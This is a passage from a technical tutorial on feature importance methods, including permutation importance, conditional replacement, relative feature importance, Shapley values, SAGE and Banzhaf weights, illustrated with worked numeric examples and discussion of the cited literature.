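A score per row therefore combines two gains from restoring a feature, a more accurate average prediction and less variance between draws. In the duplicate example with joint draws, restoring X1 alone improves the averaged prediction by 12 and cuts the variance from 25 to 13, which gives the earlier score of 24. With averaged predictions, X1 scores 12 when restored alone and 4 when restored after all the other features, while X3 scores 9 in both cases.

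The two versions differ more seriously when the model uses a feature by mistake. Suppose the model also adds 2·x4, where X4 is unrelated to the target and to the other features. Restoring X4 replaces one irrelevant number with another, so its score per row is 0 over any baseline set. With averaged predictions, the term is absent until the analyst restores X4, which adds an error with an average square of 4. X4 therefore scores −4, and the analyst can see that the model would do better without it.

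Averaging over m draws takes m passes for each set, and with too few draws, some of the variance remains. Ten draws leave a tenth of it, so X1 restored alone would score 13.2 instead of 12. Filling in the mean takes only one pass and gives the same result as averaging in a linear model, but not in general. For the model x², where x has mean zero and variance one, the prediction at the mean is 0 and the average prediction is 1.

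### Conditional draws and associative importance

All the rules above fill in the unrestored features without using the values of the restored ones. A conditional draw instead samples the unrestored features from their distribution given the restored ones. If temperature is restored to 30 °C in the bicycle data, a conditional draw for season would nearly always be summer, while a marginal draw would be winter about a quarter of the time.

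Restoring a variable then also partly rebuilds the features that depend on it. König and colleagues call the resulting score "associative importance" in the DEDACT paper, to distinguish it from the direct importance of their Definition 1. Their Definition 2 takes a set of variables of interest J and a context set C, which has the role of the baseline set:

AI(J | C) = E[ L(f(x̃^C), Y) ] − E[ L(f(x̃^(C ∪ J)), Y) ]

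Here x̃^S is an input with the true values of the variables in S and draws conditional on those values for all the others. The draws may depend on the real row only through S, so they can't add information about the target.

Suppose Y = 2·X2, the model predicts 2·x2, and X1 is a variable that the model ignores but that has a correlation of 0.5 with X2. Both variables are normal with mean zero and variance one. The direct importance of X1 is zero over every baseline set. Under conditional replacement with averaged predictions, restoring X1 alone moves the best guess for X2 from 0 to 0.5·X1. The prediction becomes X1 and the loss falls from 4 to 3, so the associative importance of X1 is 1. Once X2 is in the context set, the associative importance of X1 is 0. The same mechanism reveals the influence of ethnicity on a model that uses only zip code and job experience, because knowing a person's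 ethnicity makes some zip codes more likely.

Nonzero direct importance shows that a feature affects the model's output, whereas nonzero associative importance shows that the variables in J carry information about the target that C lacks, but not that the model uses them. König and colleagues prove the claim about associative importance for losses computed per row. For averaged predictions, they also require squared loss or cross-entropy and a model that is optimal for that loss. The mistaken term 2·x4 shows why the model must be optimal, since it gives X4 an averaged score of −4 under conditional replacement too, although X4 is unrelated to the target.

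In the duplicate example, a conditional draw for X2 given X1 always equals X1. Restoring X1 alone therefore restores both copies, and X1 scores 16 with averaged predictions. When X1 is restored after all the other features, it scores 0 because the draw for X1 given X2 is already correct. X3 scores 9 in both cases. These scores stay the same if the model gives all the weight to one copy, so a copy that the model ignores also scores 16 when restored alone. Chen and colleagues note that conditional replacement spreads credit among correlated features like this, which some analysts may not want.

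The main drawback is that the analyst must estimate a conditional distribution for every set S in the calculation, which Chen and colleagues describe as challenging. Errors are hard to notice because a sampler that misses a dependence still returns plausible values. If it missed the link between X1 and X2 entirely, it would produce marginal draws, and the scores of X1 would become 12 and 4 again.

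### Refitting as a replacement rule

A model refitted without the missing features needs no replacement values for them. With a perfect learner and squared loss, its scores match those obtained by drawing the missing features from their conditional distribution given X_S and averaging the original model's predictions. In that case the original model predicts E[Y | X], and averaging this over the draws gives E[Y | X_S], which is also what a model trained only on S would predict. Conditional replacement therefore gives X1 the same scores as LOCI (16) and LOCO (0).

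The match fails when the original model missed something. If the fitted model in the duplicate example were 2·x1 + 2·x2, without X3, X3 would score 0 under any replacement rule that keeps this model, but refitting with a better learner would give it a score of 9. Refitting therefore measures what the training procedure can extract from a set of features. Like LOCO, it requires a training run for each set.

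### Inputs that never occur

Ewald and colleagues also use cancelling terms, like those in their simulation, to prove that PFI can be positive for a feature unrelated to the target. In this example, the model is x1 − x2, where X2 is an exact copy of X1 and Y is independent of both. All three variables have mean zero and variance one. On real rows, the prediction is always 0 and the loss is 1. Shuffling X1 changes the prediction to X̃1 − X2, which has variance 2. The loss rises to 3, so X1 has a PFI of 2.

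Restoring X1 alone gives it a score of the opposite sign. With joint draws, the two donor values are equal and also cancel, so the loss with nothing restored is again 1. Restoring X1 changes the prediction to X1 − X̃2 and raises the loss to 3, which gives X1 a score of −2. Restoring X2 as well brings the loss back to 1. Under conditional replacement, the two values always match, so X1 scores 0 in both cases.

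The table shows the scores of X1 and X3 from the duplicate example and X1 from this cancelling example under each rule. The first number in each cell is the feature's score when it is restored alone, and the second is its score when it is restored on top of all the other features.

| Replacement rule | Duplicate: X1 | Duplicate: X3 | Cancelling: X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint draw, loss per row | 24, 8 | 18, 18 | −2, 2 |
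| Separate shuffles, loss per row | 16, 8 | 18, 18 | 0, 2 |
| Fixed value at the mean | 12, 4 | 9, 9 | −1, 1 |
| Joint draw, averaged predictions | 12, 4 | 9, 9 | −1, 1 |
| Conditional draw, loss per row | 32, 0 | 18, 18 | 0, 0 |
| Conditional draw, averaged predictions | 16, 0 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
| Refitted model, perfect learner | 16, 0 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |

The nonzero scores in the last column come from evaluating the model on combinations of values that never occur. In real data x1 and x2 are always equal, so training does not determine what the model predicts when they differ. The model 10·x1 − 10·x2 makes the same predictions on every real row, but X1 would score −200 alone and 200 over X2 with joint draws. The statisticians Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou call this problem extrapolation and object to permuting correlated features because of it.

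Extrapolation can be informative, however. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) argues that evaluating a model over a wider range of inputs gives more insight into its mechanism, and that this insight is highly desirable for purposes such as safety. If x1 and x2 were readings from two sensors that normally agree, a PFI of 2 would correctly show that the predictions get worse when one sensor fails. Conditional replacement would not show this, because it never evaluates the model on readings that disagree.

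A feature that is independent of Y on its own can also have a positive PFI because it interacts with another feature. In a second example from Ewald and colleagues, X1 and X2 are independent coin flips, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each coin alone is independent of Y, but shuffling either one reduces a perfect model's accuracy to chance. All four combinations of the coins occur in the data, so the model isn't extrapolating, and the score reflects a real interaction.

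A feature can also score zero and still be associated with Y. Suppose X2 determines the mean of Y, and X1 determines only how widely Y scatters around that mean. With squared loss, the best model predicts the mean and ignores X1. Perturbing X1 then changes no prediction, so restoring it after all the other features gives it a score of zero, whether the analyst uses marginal or conditional draws.

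### Relative feature importance

Marginal and conditional replacement are the two ends of a range. König, Molnar and colleagues define relative feature importance (RFI) for the cases in between. RFI keeps every feature except j at its true value and draws a replacement for j from its distribution given a chosen conditioning set G. The score is the resulting rise in loss:

RFI of j given G = E[ L(f(x̃_j^G, x_rest), Y) ] − E[ L(f(x), Y) ]

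where x̃_j^G is the draw for feature j and x_rest holds the true values of all the others. With an empty G, this is PFI. When G contains all the other features, it is conditional feature importance (CFI), which is also the associative importance of j over all the others.

The conditioning set is not a baseline set, because it only affects how well the replacement for j fits the other features. The duplicate example gives different scores for X1 when the same set serves as one or the other, with joint draws for the first column of scores and losses computed per row in both:

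| Set | X1 scored over this baseline set | RFI of X1 given this conditioning set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 8 |
| {X2} | 8 | 0 |
| {X3} | 24 | 8 |
| {X2, X3} | 8 | 0 |

A reader who mistook the RFI of 8 given {X3} for a score over the baseline set {X3} would think X1 adds only a third as much to X3 alone as it does in this model.

G can also include variables that the model never received. For example, an analyst could compute the RFI of zip code given ethnicity even if ethnicity was not an input. König and colleagues prove that if adding variables to G changes the score, then j depends on those variables given the rest of G. If conditioning on ethnicity lowered the score for zip code, that would be evidence that the two are related. Unlike associative importance, RFI is always zero for a feature that the model ignores.

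RFI can be nonzero because j carries information about the target that G lacks, or because the draw has broken a relationship between j and the features outside G. When G contains all the other features, only the first cause is possible. Each score requires only one conditional distribution, that of j given G. König and colleagues estimate it with samplers from research on knockoffs, which are synthetic stand-ins for variables.

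### Tests that change the reference value

Most experiments on replacement rules concern attribution methods for images, which assign an importance to each pixel. Two common tests of these methods, deletion and insertion, need a reference value themselves. Deletion replaces pixels with the reference value, starting with the ones the method ranks highest, and sums the classifier's output for the image's class at each step. A low total is good because it means the output fell early. Insertion starts with an image made only of reference values and restores the true pixels in the same order, so a high total is good.

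Picard and colleagues found the unstable ranking mentioned earlier when they used deletion to rank more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 image classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. Insertion gave a much more stable ranking across 11 references and 14,000 explanations, but about 80 percent of its score came from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion favours any method that brings the classifier back to familiar inputs in few steps, whatever the reference. The agreement between references is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is right.

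The choice of reference can change which method scores best. In a linear model, let w_i be the weight of pixel i and x_i its value. Replacing the pixel with zero lowers the output by w_i·x_i, so the best deletion order depends on this product, which methods such as Gradient×Input compute. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel instead changes the output by w_i/2 on average, so the best order depends only on the weights, which the Saliency method computes.

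Picard and colleagues also compared how much class evidence each reference removed and how far it moved images from the training data. The existing references that removed more evidence also moved images further. Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve this, since the filling can contain the evidence the analyst wants to remove. In their example, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and the generative model replaces the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead optimised an image until the activations just before the classifier's last layer were close to zero. This gave a better trade-off, but each classifier needs its own reference image.

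The reference also matters for Integrated Gradients, which moves the whole input gradually from a reference to its true values and accumulates the model's gradient along the way. The scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the real input and the reference, so changing the reference changes the total that is divided among the features. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares its method with nine others, several of which start from a black image, one from a blurred image, and another from adversarial examples. Differences between the methods' results can therefore come from the reference as well as from the path between it and the input.

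A sensible reference can be hard to find even for a model with three inputs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three chaotic equations that weather scientists use as a test case. The network explained 99.99 percent of the variance in held-out data. Gradient×Input implicitly compares each state with zero, but the system never reaches the state where all three variables are zero. Standardising the inputs makes zero the mean state, which may also be unrealistic. For weather forecasts, Higgs and colleagues suggest alternatives such as the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another member of an ensemble of forecasts.

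They also compared methods with a built-in reference, methods with a chosen one, and plain gradients, which have none. The signed scores from plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with those from methods with a built-in reference (−0.08 to 0.02). These methods differ in their calculations as well as their references, so we can't tell from the correlations how much of the disagreement the reference causes.

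Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, isolated the replacement rule more directly. They trained a network to find flooded areas in satellite radar images, using about 450 images from eleven floods. They then replaced one small window at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of water fell elsewhere in the flooded area. Each window was thus scored over all the rest of the image, and five replacement rules gave different maps:

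- The lowest value in the image channel made background areas look more important than water. Water reflects little of the radar signal, so this value resembles water, and inserting it into the background confuses the network.
- The average background value made water look helpful in some scenes and harmful in others. Random values from the surrounding area and patches from other images gave similar maps on average, because most of the data is background.
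- Shuffling the pixels within a window highlighted the water's edge. This keeps the brightness values and destroys only their arrangement, which matters most where water meets land.

The differences between scenes call for some caution because Schlegel and Hänsch grouped the scenes partly by their scores with the average background value. Some contrast between the groups under that rule was therefore inevitable.

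Schlegel and Hänsch then removed the highest-ranked windows first and tracked how well the network still found the water in 44 test images. Under the lowest-value rule, accuracy in the groups of scenes they describe held up until they had removed at least 60 percent of the windows, which suggests that the top-ranked windows were not the ones the network needed. Under the average-background rule, accuracy fell sharply early on in two of the five groups. This check also needed a replacement rule. Random noise made the network label the removed areas as water, so they replaced water with the average background value and background with the average water value. Replacing water this way closely resembles the average-background rule, so the check may have favoured that rule.

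## Combining the scores from all baseline sets

A feature has four baseline sets when the model has three inputs, and 2,048 when it has 12. An analyst who has no reason to choose one of them can score the feature with each set and average the results. The usual weights for this average come from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups divide what they earn together, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953. Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees work that day. An employee's share is a weighted average of the extra profit they bring to each possible group of colleagues.

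### Averaging over random orders

Restoring the features one at a time always divides the total recovery exactly, but the shares depend on the order. The Shapley value removes this dependence by using every order:

1. List all the orders in which the d features could be restored. There are d! = d × (d − 1) × … × 1 of them.
2. In each order, score every feature over the ones that came before it.
3. Average each feature's scores over all the orders.

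Three features can be ordered in six ways. The table lists the scores of X1, X2 and X3, in that sequence, for the interaction example (Y = 3·X1 + 4·X2·X3) and the duplicate example (X2 copies X1). All scores use joint draws and a loss computed per row.

| Order of restoring | Interaction: X1, X2, X3 | Duplicate: X1, X2, X3 |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 18, 0, 32 | 24, 8, 18 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 18, 32, 0 | 24, 8, 18 |
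| X2, X1, X3 | 18, 0, 32 | 8, 24, 18 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 18, 0, 32 | 8, 24, 18 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 18, 32, 0 | 24, 8, 18 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 18, 32, 0 | 8, 24, 18 |
| Average | 18, 16, 16 | 16, 16, 18 |

In the interaction example, X2 gets 32 when X3 has already been restored and 0 otherwise. X3 comes before X2 in half of the orders, so X2 averages 16. In the duplicate example, a copy gets 24 if it comes before the other copy and 8 if it comes after. Every row sums to 50, so the averages also sum to 50.

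Many orders give a feature the same baseline set, because only the set of earlier features matters and not their sequence. The features in S can come before j in |S|! sequences, and the remaining features can follow it in (d − |S| − 1)! sequences. Multiplying these counts and dividing by d! gives the weight of S in the Shapley value:

φ_j = Σ over all S without j of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

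In a random order, feature j is equally likely to occupy any of the d positions, so the number of features before it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to d − 1. Each set size therefore gets a total weight of 1/d in the Shapley value, divided equally among the sets of that size. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) write the Shapley value as a plain average of d numbers, each the feature's average score over baseline sets of one size.

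With three features, the empty set and the set of both other features have a weight of 1/3 each, and the two single-feature sets have 1/6 each. With the 12 features of the bicycle data, the empty set and the set of all 11 other features have a weight of 1/12 each. The 462 baseline sets with five features share another 1/12, so each has a weight of about 1/5,500.

With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of its score when restored alone and its score when restored after the other feature. In the earlier notation, the Shapley values are a + c/2 and b + c/2, so each feature gets half of the cooperative impact c, whether c comes from interaction or redundancy. If the target is the product of k independent features with mean zero, each feature gets 1/k of the total recovery, whereas PFI gives each feature the full amount.

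Averaging can also cancel large scores. In the example where the model is x1 − x2 and the two features are identical, joint draws give X1 a score of −2 when it is restored alone and 2 when X2 is already restored. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0, the same as for a feature that the model ignores. Under separate shuffles, the scores are 0 and 2, which average to 1. Averaging therefore removes the need to choose a baseline set, but the result still depends on the replacement rule.

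### Four properties that determine the weights

Shapley proved that his average is the only way to assign scores that has four properties, which the literature calls axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total recovery, v(D) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** if two features add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them, they get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
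- **Linearity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

PFI lacks efficiency, as its total of 82 in the interaction example showed, and restoring features in a single order lacks symmetry. The proof takes the function v as given, so it doesn't show whether an analyst should use marginal or conditional draws, or whether the four properties suit the analyst's purpose.

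### SAGE

Covert and colleagues apply the Shapley value to a model's loss and call the result Shapley additive global importance (SAGE). Their definition uses conditional replacement with averaged predictions:

f_S(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

v(S) = E[ L(E[f(X)], Y) ] − E[ L(f_S(X_S), Y) ]

Evaluating v for every set is impractical with many features, so they sample random orders and data rows:

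1. Compute the model's mean prediction over the data.
2. Pick a random row and a random order of the features. Compute the loss of the mean prediction on this row's target.
3. Restore the next feature in the order. Draw values for the features that are still missing m times, run the model on each completed row, and average the m predictions.
4. Compute the loss of this averaged prediction. Credit the feature with the previous loss minus the new one.
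5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every feature is back, then return to step 2 with a new row and a new order.
6. After n rounds, divide each feature's accumulated credit by n.

Suppose the algorithm picks a row of the duplicate example with X1 = X2 = 1 and X3 = −1, so Y is 1. The mean prediction is 0, which has a loss of 1. If the order is X3, X1, X2, restoring X3 changes the averaged prediction to −3 and raises the loss to 16, so X3 gets a credit of −15. Restoring X1 then moves the prediction to −1 and lowers the loss to 4, so X1 gets 12. Restoring X2 makes the prediction correct, so X2 gets 4. The credits sum to 1, which is how much the full model reduces the loss on this row. One round gives a poor estimate of a feature's importance, but over many rounds the scores approach 8, 8 and 9. These are half of the earlier Shapley values because averaging the predictions removes the variance between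 draws.

Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional draws, but their experiments use marginal draws, which are much easier to obtain. Suppose the model in the duplicate example gives weight a to X1 and 4 − a to X2. With marginal draws and averaged predictions, the Shapley values of the copies are 4·a and 4·(4 − a), so a copy that the model ignores scores zero. With conditional draws, each copy scores 8 for every a, since knowing either copy reveals both. SAGE therefore reflects how the model uses its inputs when the draws are marginal, and the information those inputs carry when the draws are conditional.

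This link to information is exact when the model is a perfect classifier and the loss is cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct class. The value v(S) is then the mutual information between Y and the features in S, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing them. The conditional SAGE value of j is the Shapley-weighted average of the conditional mutual information I(Y; X_j | X_S), the further reduction from learning X_j when X_S is already known. In the earlier example where Y is 1 if exactly one of two coins shows 1, a coin provides 0 bits alone and 1 bit once the other coin is known, so each coin scores 0.5 bits. Information is never negative, so a negative score is evidence that the model is imperfect, the draws are not truly conditional, or the estimate is noisy.

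### What SAGE costs, and when to stop

Burk and colleagues implement the version of SAGE that evaluates each set on all the held-out rows. With d features and P random orders, it evaluates 1 + d·P sets, because the empty set needs only one evaluation. For 12 features and ten orders, that is 121 sets, the same as the number of passes PFI needs with ten repeats. But most of these sets have missing features and need many draws per row, so with 100 draws the total is about 11,000 passes. More draws make the scores more stable but take more time and memory.

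An analyst could also use SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to single predictions or their losses, to explain the loss on every row separately, and then average the results. Because the Shapley value is linear, this gives the same values. Covert and colleagues found that it takes between a hundred and ten thousand times as many model evaluations as SAGE, and that this ratio is roughly proportional to the number of rows.

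SAGE needs a rule for when to stop sampling. If the credits of feature i vary between rounds with standard deviation σ_i, its score after n rounds has a standard deviation of about σ_i/√n. Covert and colleagues stop when the largest of these falls below a fraction t of the range of the scores:

max σ_i/√n < t · (highest score − lowest score)

Covert and colleagues suggest t = 0.01. For scores of 8, 8 and 9, the range is 1, so the algorithm stops once the largest standard deviation falls below 0.01. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Because the rule limits the error relative to the whole range, two features with nearly equal scores can still be in the wrong order when the algorithm stops. Covert and colleagues also use the standard deviations to draw confidence intervals, but Burk and colleagues do not offer these as statistical inference because nobody has established how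 often the intervals contain the true value.

### The Shapley value as an approximation

Covert and colleagues also treat the Shapley values as additive predictions of v(S), as they did with PFI, but with a constant of zero. The Shapley values are then the list of scores that minimises

Σ over S of w(S) · ( Σ_{i in S} φ_i − v(S) )², where w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|)·|S|·(d − |S|) ]

and C(d, |S|) is the number of sets with |S| features. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the set of all features, so the predictions must be exact there. In between, the fit is a compromise. With three features, all six remaining sets have the same weight. In the interaction example, the scores 18, 16 and 16 predict 16 for {X2}, whose value is 0, and 34 for {X1, X2}, whose value is 18. They predict the values of {X1} and {X2, X3} correctly. PFI predicted −32 for the empty set, which is a larger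 error than any of these, but no list of three numbers can describe the model exactly.

An analyst who wants to know the value of a particular set should therefore compute it directly instead of adding up Shapley values.

### Favouring small or large sets

The four properties together require every set size to have the same total weight, but other weights are possible without efficiency. The simplest alternative is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the analysis of voting power and gives each baseline set the same weight, 1/2^(d−1). Because most sets are medium-sized, sets of four to seven features get 77 percent of the total weight when there are 12 features, compared with a third under the Shapley value.

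In both three-feature examples, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical. They can differ only when at least three features contribute jointly. If the target is the product of ten independent features with mean zero, the Shapley value gives each feature a tenth of the recovery, while the Banzhaf value gives each 1/512, so the Banzhaf scores add up to about 2 percent of the total. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that the two often rank features similarly in practice. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) partly explains this for single-prediction scores combined over a data set. The two values agree completely if the features are binary, all their combinations are equally common, and the model is monotone, meaning that a given change to a feature never raises the prediction in some rows and lowers it in others.

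The weighted Banzhaf value, which *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) extends to groups of features, adds a setting p. Each of the other features enters the baseline set independently with probability p. A small p favours small baseline sets and approaches the score of a feature restored alone, while a p close to 1 approaches its score over all the others. In the duplicate example, the other copy is absent with probability 1 − p, so X1 scores

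24·(1 − p) + 8·p = 24 − 16·p

and X3 scores 18 for every p. X1 ranks above X3 if p is below 0.375 and below it otherwise. Averaging this score over all p from 0 to 1 gives 16, the Shapley value. This holds for any model, so the Shapley value is itself a blend of every preference between small and large sets.

Kwon and Zou learn the weights of the different set sizes from data. They work with single predictions and consider a feature influential if knowing its value brings the expected prediction close to the actual one. In one of their settings, the model is 1.5·x1 + x2 and the features have a correlation of 0.6. For a row with x1 = 1 and x2 = −2, the prediction is −0.5. Knowing only x1 gives an expected prediction of 2.1, and knowing only x2 gives −3.8, so x1 comes closer. But the Shapley values are 2.7 for x1 and −3.2 for x2, so x2 ranks first by size. Such reversals were more common at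 the higher of the two correlations they tried. Their learned weights recovered predictions better on several real data sets.

The test, however, favors some baseline sets over others. It restores features in ranked order and adds up the error remaining after each step. With two features, the total depends only on how much error each feature removes when restored alone. Another purpose, such as finding the sensor whose loss would most increase a working model's error, would need a different test.

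### Restricting the orders

Another option is to keep efficiency and give up symmetry. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes averaging over orders with unequal probabilities, so that the analyst can use causal knowledge. If one variable influences another, the analyst can allow only the orders in which the cause comes first. The cause then gets credit for any information the two share. Placing causes last instead favours the variables closest to the outcome.

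Suppose X1 in the duplicate example is an original measurement and X2 is a copy of it. Three of the six orders place X1 before X2. X1 scores 24 in all of them, X2 scores 8 and X3 scores 18, and these again add up to 50. The same kind of restriction has a less obvious effect in the interaction example, where putting X2 before X3 gives the whole 32 to X3.

The analyst can order the features with only partial causal knowledge. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), one known cause can come first, with the remaining features following in random order. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) lets the user group features, order the groups by cause and effect, and treat the members of each group equally. These choices need evidence from outside the model, because the value function is the same whichever copy came first.

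### Taking the highest score

Averaging over baseline sets has a drawback for someone who wants to discover what is related to a disease. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three independent binary features, in which the target is 1 if the first feature and at least one of the other two are 1. With mutual information as the value function, the Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. With three more copies of the first feature in the data, each of the four copies scores 0.15 and the other two features rise to 0.18 each. A scientist who suspects a biological mechanism and so measures many proteins connected with it would make each protein look less important.

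Catav and colleagues replace the average with the maximum:

I_j = max over all S without j of [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

They derive it from three requirements of their own. A feature's score must be at least the amount it adds to v when all the other features are present. Removing other features from the data must never raise its score. The scores must also be the lowest that satisfy the first two requirements. They also assume that adding features never lowers v, which holds for a perfect refitted model but not always for a fixed one.

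In the binary example, the maximum gives the first feature a score of 0.75 and the other two 0.25 each, with or without the extra copies. In the duplicate example, X1 and X2 score 24 each and X3 scores 18. Restoring each feature alone gives the same scores, because a redundant feature is most useful when its partner is missing. The table compares the ways of combining the scores, again with joint draws and the loss computed per row.

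| Duplicate example | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley or Banzhaf value | 16 | 16 | 18 | 50 |
| Weighted Banzhaf value, p = 0.25 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 58 |
| Weighted Banzhaf value, p = 0.75 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 42 |
| Only orders with X1 before X2 | 24 | 8 | 18 | 50 |
| Maximum over baseline sets | 24 | 24 | 18 | 66 |

The maximum also detects X2, which both extremes missed in the earlier case where Y = 4·X2·X3 and X2 has an exact copy. With refitting, X2 has a maximum of 16 but a Shapley value of 16/6, or about 2.7, because only one of the six orders puts X3 before X2 and the copy after it.

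The features' maximum scores can add up to far more than the total recovery, so they do not divide that total among the features. Searching all the baseline sets for the maximum is as impractical as computing an exact Shapley value. If v is known exactly, checking only some of the sets gives a lower bound on the maximum. When v is estimated, the largest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and even a useless feature can get a positive score by chance.

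### The case against averaging

X2 in the interaction example and X1 in the duplicate example both have a Shapley average of 16, even though X2 is useless without X3 and X1 is most useful without its copy. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the averages alone.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, make this kind of objection to Shapley values for refitted models. With squared loss, a Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores, computed for the full model and every smaller model that contains the feature. They ask why an analyst should care about these smaller models, most of which predict badly. They also argue that a LOCO score has a clear meaning, the rise in expected loss when the analyst drops a feature, but that nobody can say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. They see no reason why importance should add up to a total when features interact.

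Their other objection concerns correlated features. Let

Y = β·X1 + γ·(X2 + … + Xd) + noise

where every feature has variance one. If β is zero and the features are independent, both methods correctly give X1 a score of zero. If all the features are identical, LOCO still gives zero, but the Shapley value divides the explained variance of γ²·(d − 1)² equally among d copies. X1 then gets γ²·(d − 1)²/d, although its coefficient is zero. (Verdinelli and Wasserman print this score as γ²·d², which is larger than the variance there is to divide.) Conversely, if only X1 has a coefficient and the features are identical, its Shapley value is β²/d, which is close to zero when d is large.

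They don't claim that LOCO solves the problem, since it also gives X1 a zero in this last case. They recommend dividing the LOCO score by the part of X1's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model, this gives β² regardless of the correlations, but the correction fails for exact copies, where it divides zero by zero, and becomes unstable for near copies.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, base the objection on a single requirement, which they call the minimal axiom. A feature's importance should be zero exactly when the feature is independent of the target given all the other features, meaning that it adds no information about the target once the others are known.

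Their demonstration has two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.6. The target equals β·X0, so X1 doesn't appear in the formula. They estimated SAGE with conditional replacement 100 times, each time from 10,000 samples, using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. X1 still received a clearly positive score. In the exact calculation, X1 alone explains 0.6² = 36 percent of the target's variance and adds nothing to X0, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 18 percent of the total. X0 explains 100 percent alone and adds 64 percent to X1, so it gets the other 82 percent.

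The failure comes from averaging over sets while using conditional replacement. Under marginal replacement, X1 would score zero, because a perfect model ignores it. In a simulation with ten correlated features, the unimportant feature shown in the results got a positive score only from conditional SAGE and the two methods that estimate conditional SAGE's score for a feature restored alone, one of which is LOCI. PFI, LOCO and marginal SAGE all gave it a score of about zero.

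Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude that marginal SAGE meets the minimal axiom, but this holds in only one direction, because a feature can have a value of zero and still improve the predictions. Let Y = 0.5·X1 − X2, where both features have variance one and their correlation is 0.5. Suppose the model is perfect, and missing features are filled in with marginal draws over which the predictions are averaged. Adding X1 then contributes −0.25 when X2 is missing and 0.25 when X2 is present. The marginal SAGE value of X1 is the average of these, 0, although dropping X1 would make the predictions worse. A zero from marginal SAGE is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is unimportant than a zero from LOCO.

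The results also apply to ideal models, and a fitted model can rely on a feature that a perfect one would ignore. Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested several kinds of model and found that they largely ignored such features, but the cancelling weights that Ewald and colleagues observed show that fitted models do not always ignore them.

### The case for sharing credit

Supporters of the Shapley value regard the positive score for X1 as correct, because X1 carries information about the target that an analyst without access to X0 could use. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote a similar reply from Brian Williamson and Jean Feng, who developed a Shapley measure for refitted models. If two features are copies of each other and each predicts the target, earlier measures give both a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives them equal positive scores. Covert and colleagues criticise LOCO for the same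 reason and add that a positive score for a feature the model doesn't use may sometimes be desirable.

The minimal axiom would also require a score of zero for both copies in the duplicate example, because each adds nothing once the other is known, although together they explain 16 of the 25 units of variance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest removing repeated features first. But near copies satisfy the assumption and still get scores close to zero under LOCO, so an analyst who discarded every low-scoring feature could lose the information from both.

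The choice between the minimal axiom and sharing credit depends on the analyst's aim. The minimal axiom suits an analyst who wants the smallest set of features that still contains all the available information about the target, or wants to test whether a feature has any association with the target that the others can't account for. Sharing credit suits an analyst who wants to find every feature that carries information about the target, including measurements that could replace one another. Reyero Lobo and colleagues themselves illustrate this with the number of rooms and the floor area of a house, which carry overlapping information about its price. Someone who wants to measure what each contributes uniquely should give them less credit for the overlap, but someone who only wants to know which features are useful for prediction may not want to reduce either score.

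## Which baseline answers which question

The doctor in the earlier example wanted to know whether a set of biomarkers could replace another one. Ewald and colleagues add two questions: whether a biomarker is associated with the disease at all, and whether the best possible prediction needs it. Someone auditing the doctor's model would ask whether the model uses the biomarker. A hospital that pays for the tests would ask which of them it could stop ordering. The question determines the baseline set and narrows the choice of replacement rule:

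| Question | Baseline set | Replacement rule | Suitable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the variable tell us anything about the target by itself? | Empty | Conditional draws or a refitted model | LOCI, or v({j}) with conditional draws |
| Does it add anything to a given set G? | G | Conditional draws or a refitted model | v(G ∪ {j}) − v(G) |
| Does it add anything to all the rest? | All the other features | Conditional draws or a refitted model | LOCO or CFI |
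| Does this model use it? | All the other features | Marginal draws, same model | PFI, or the change in predictions |
| Which features could we drop together? | Everything outside the group | A model refitted without the group | LOGO, after joint perturbation as a screen |

The doctor cannot use any of these scores to determine what to treat. Symptoms help to predict a disease, but treating them does not cure it.

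### The exclusive-or example

The earlier example with two independent fair coins shows that a variable can be useless for predicting Y by itself but determine Y once another variable is known. Y is 1 when exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1, a rule called exclusive-or. If X1 is 0, Y equals X2, and if X1 is 1, Y is the opposite of X2, so Y is 1 half of the time either way. But someone who already knows X2 can work out Y exactly from X1.

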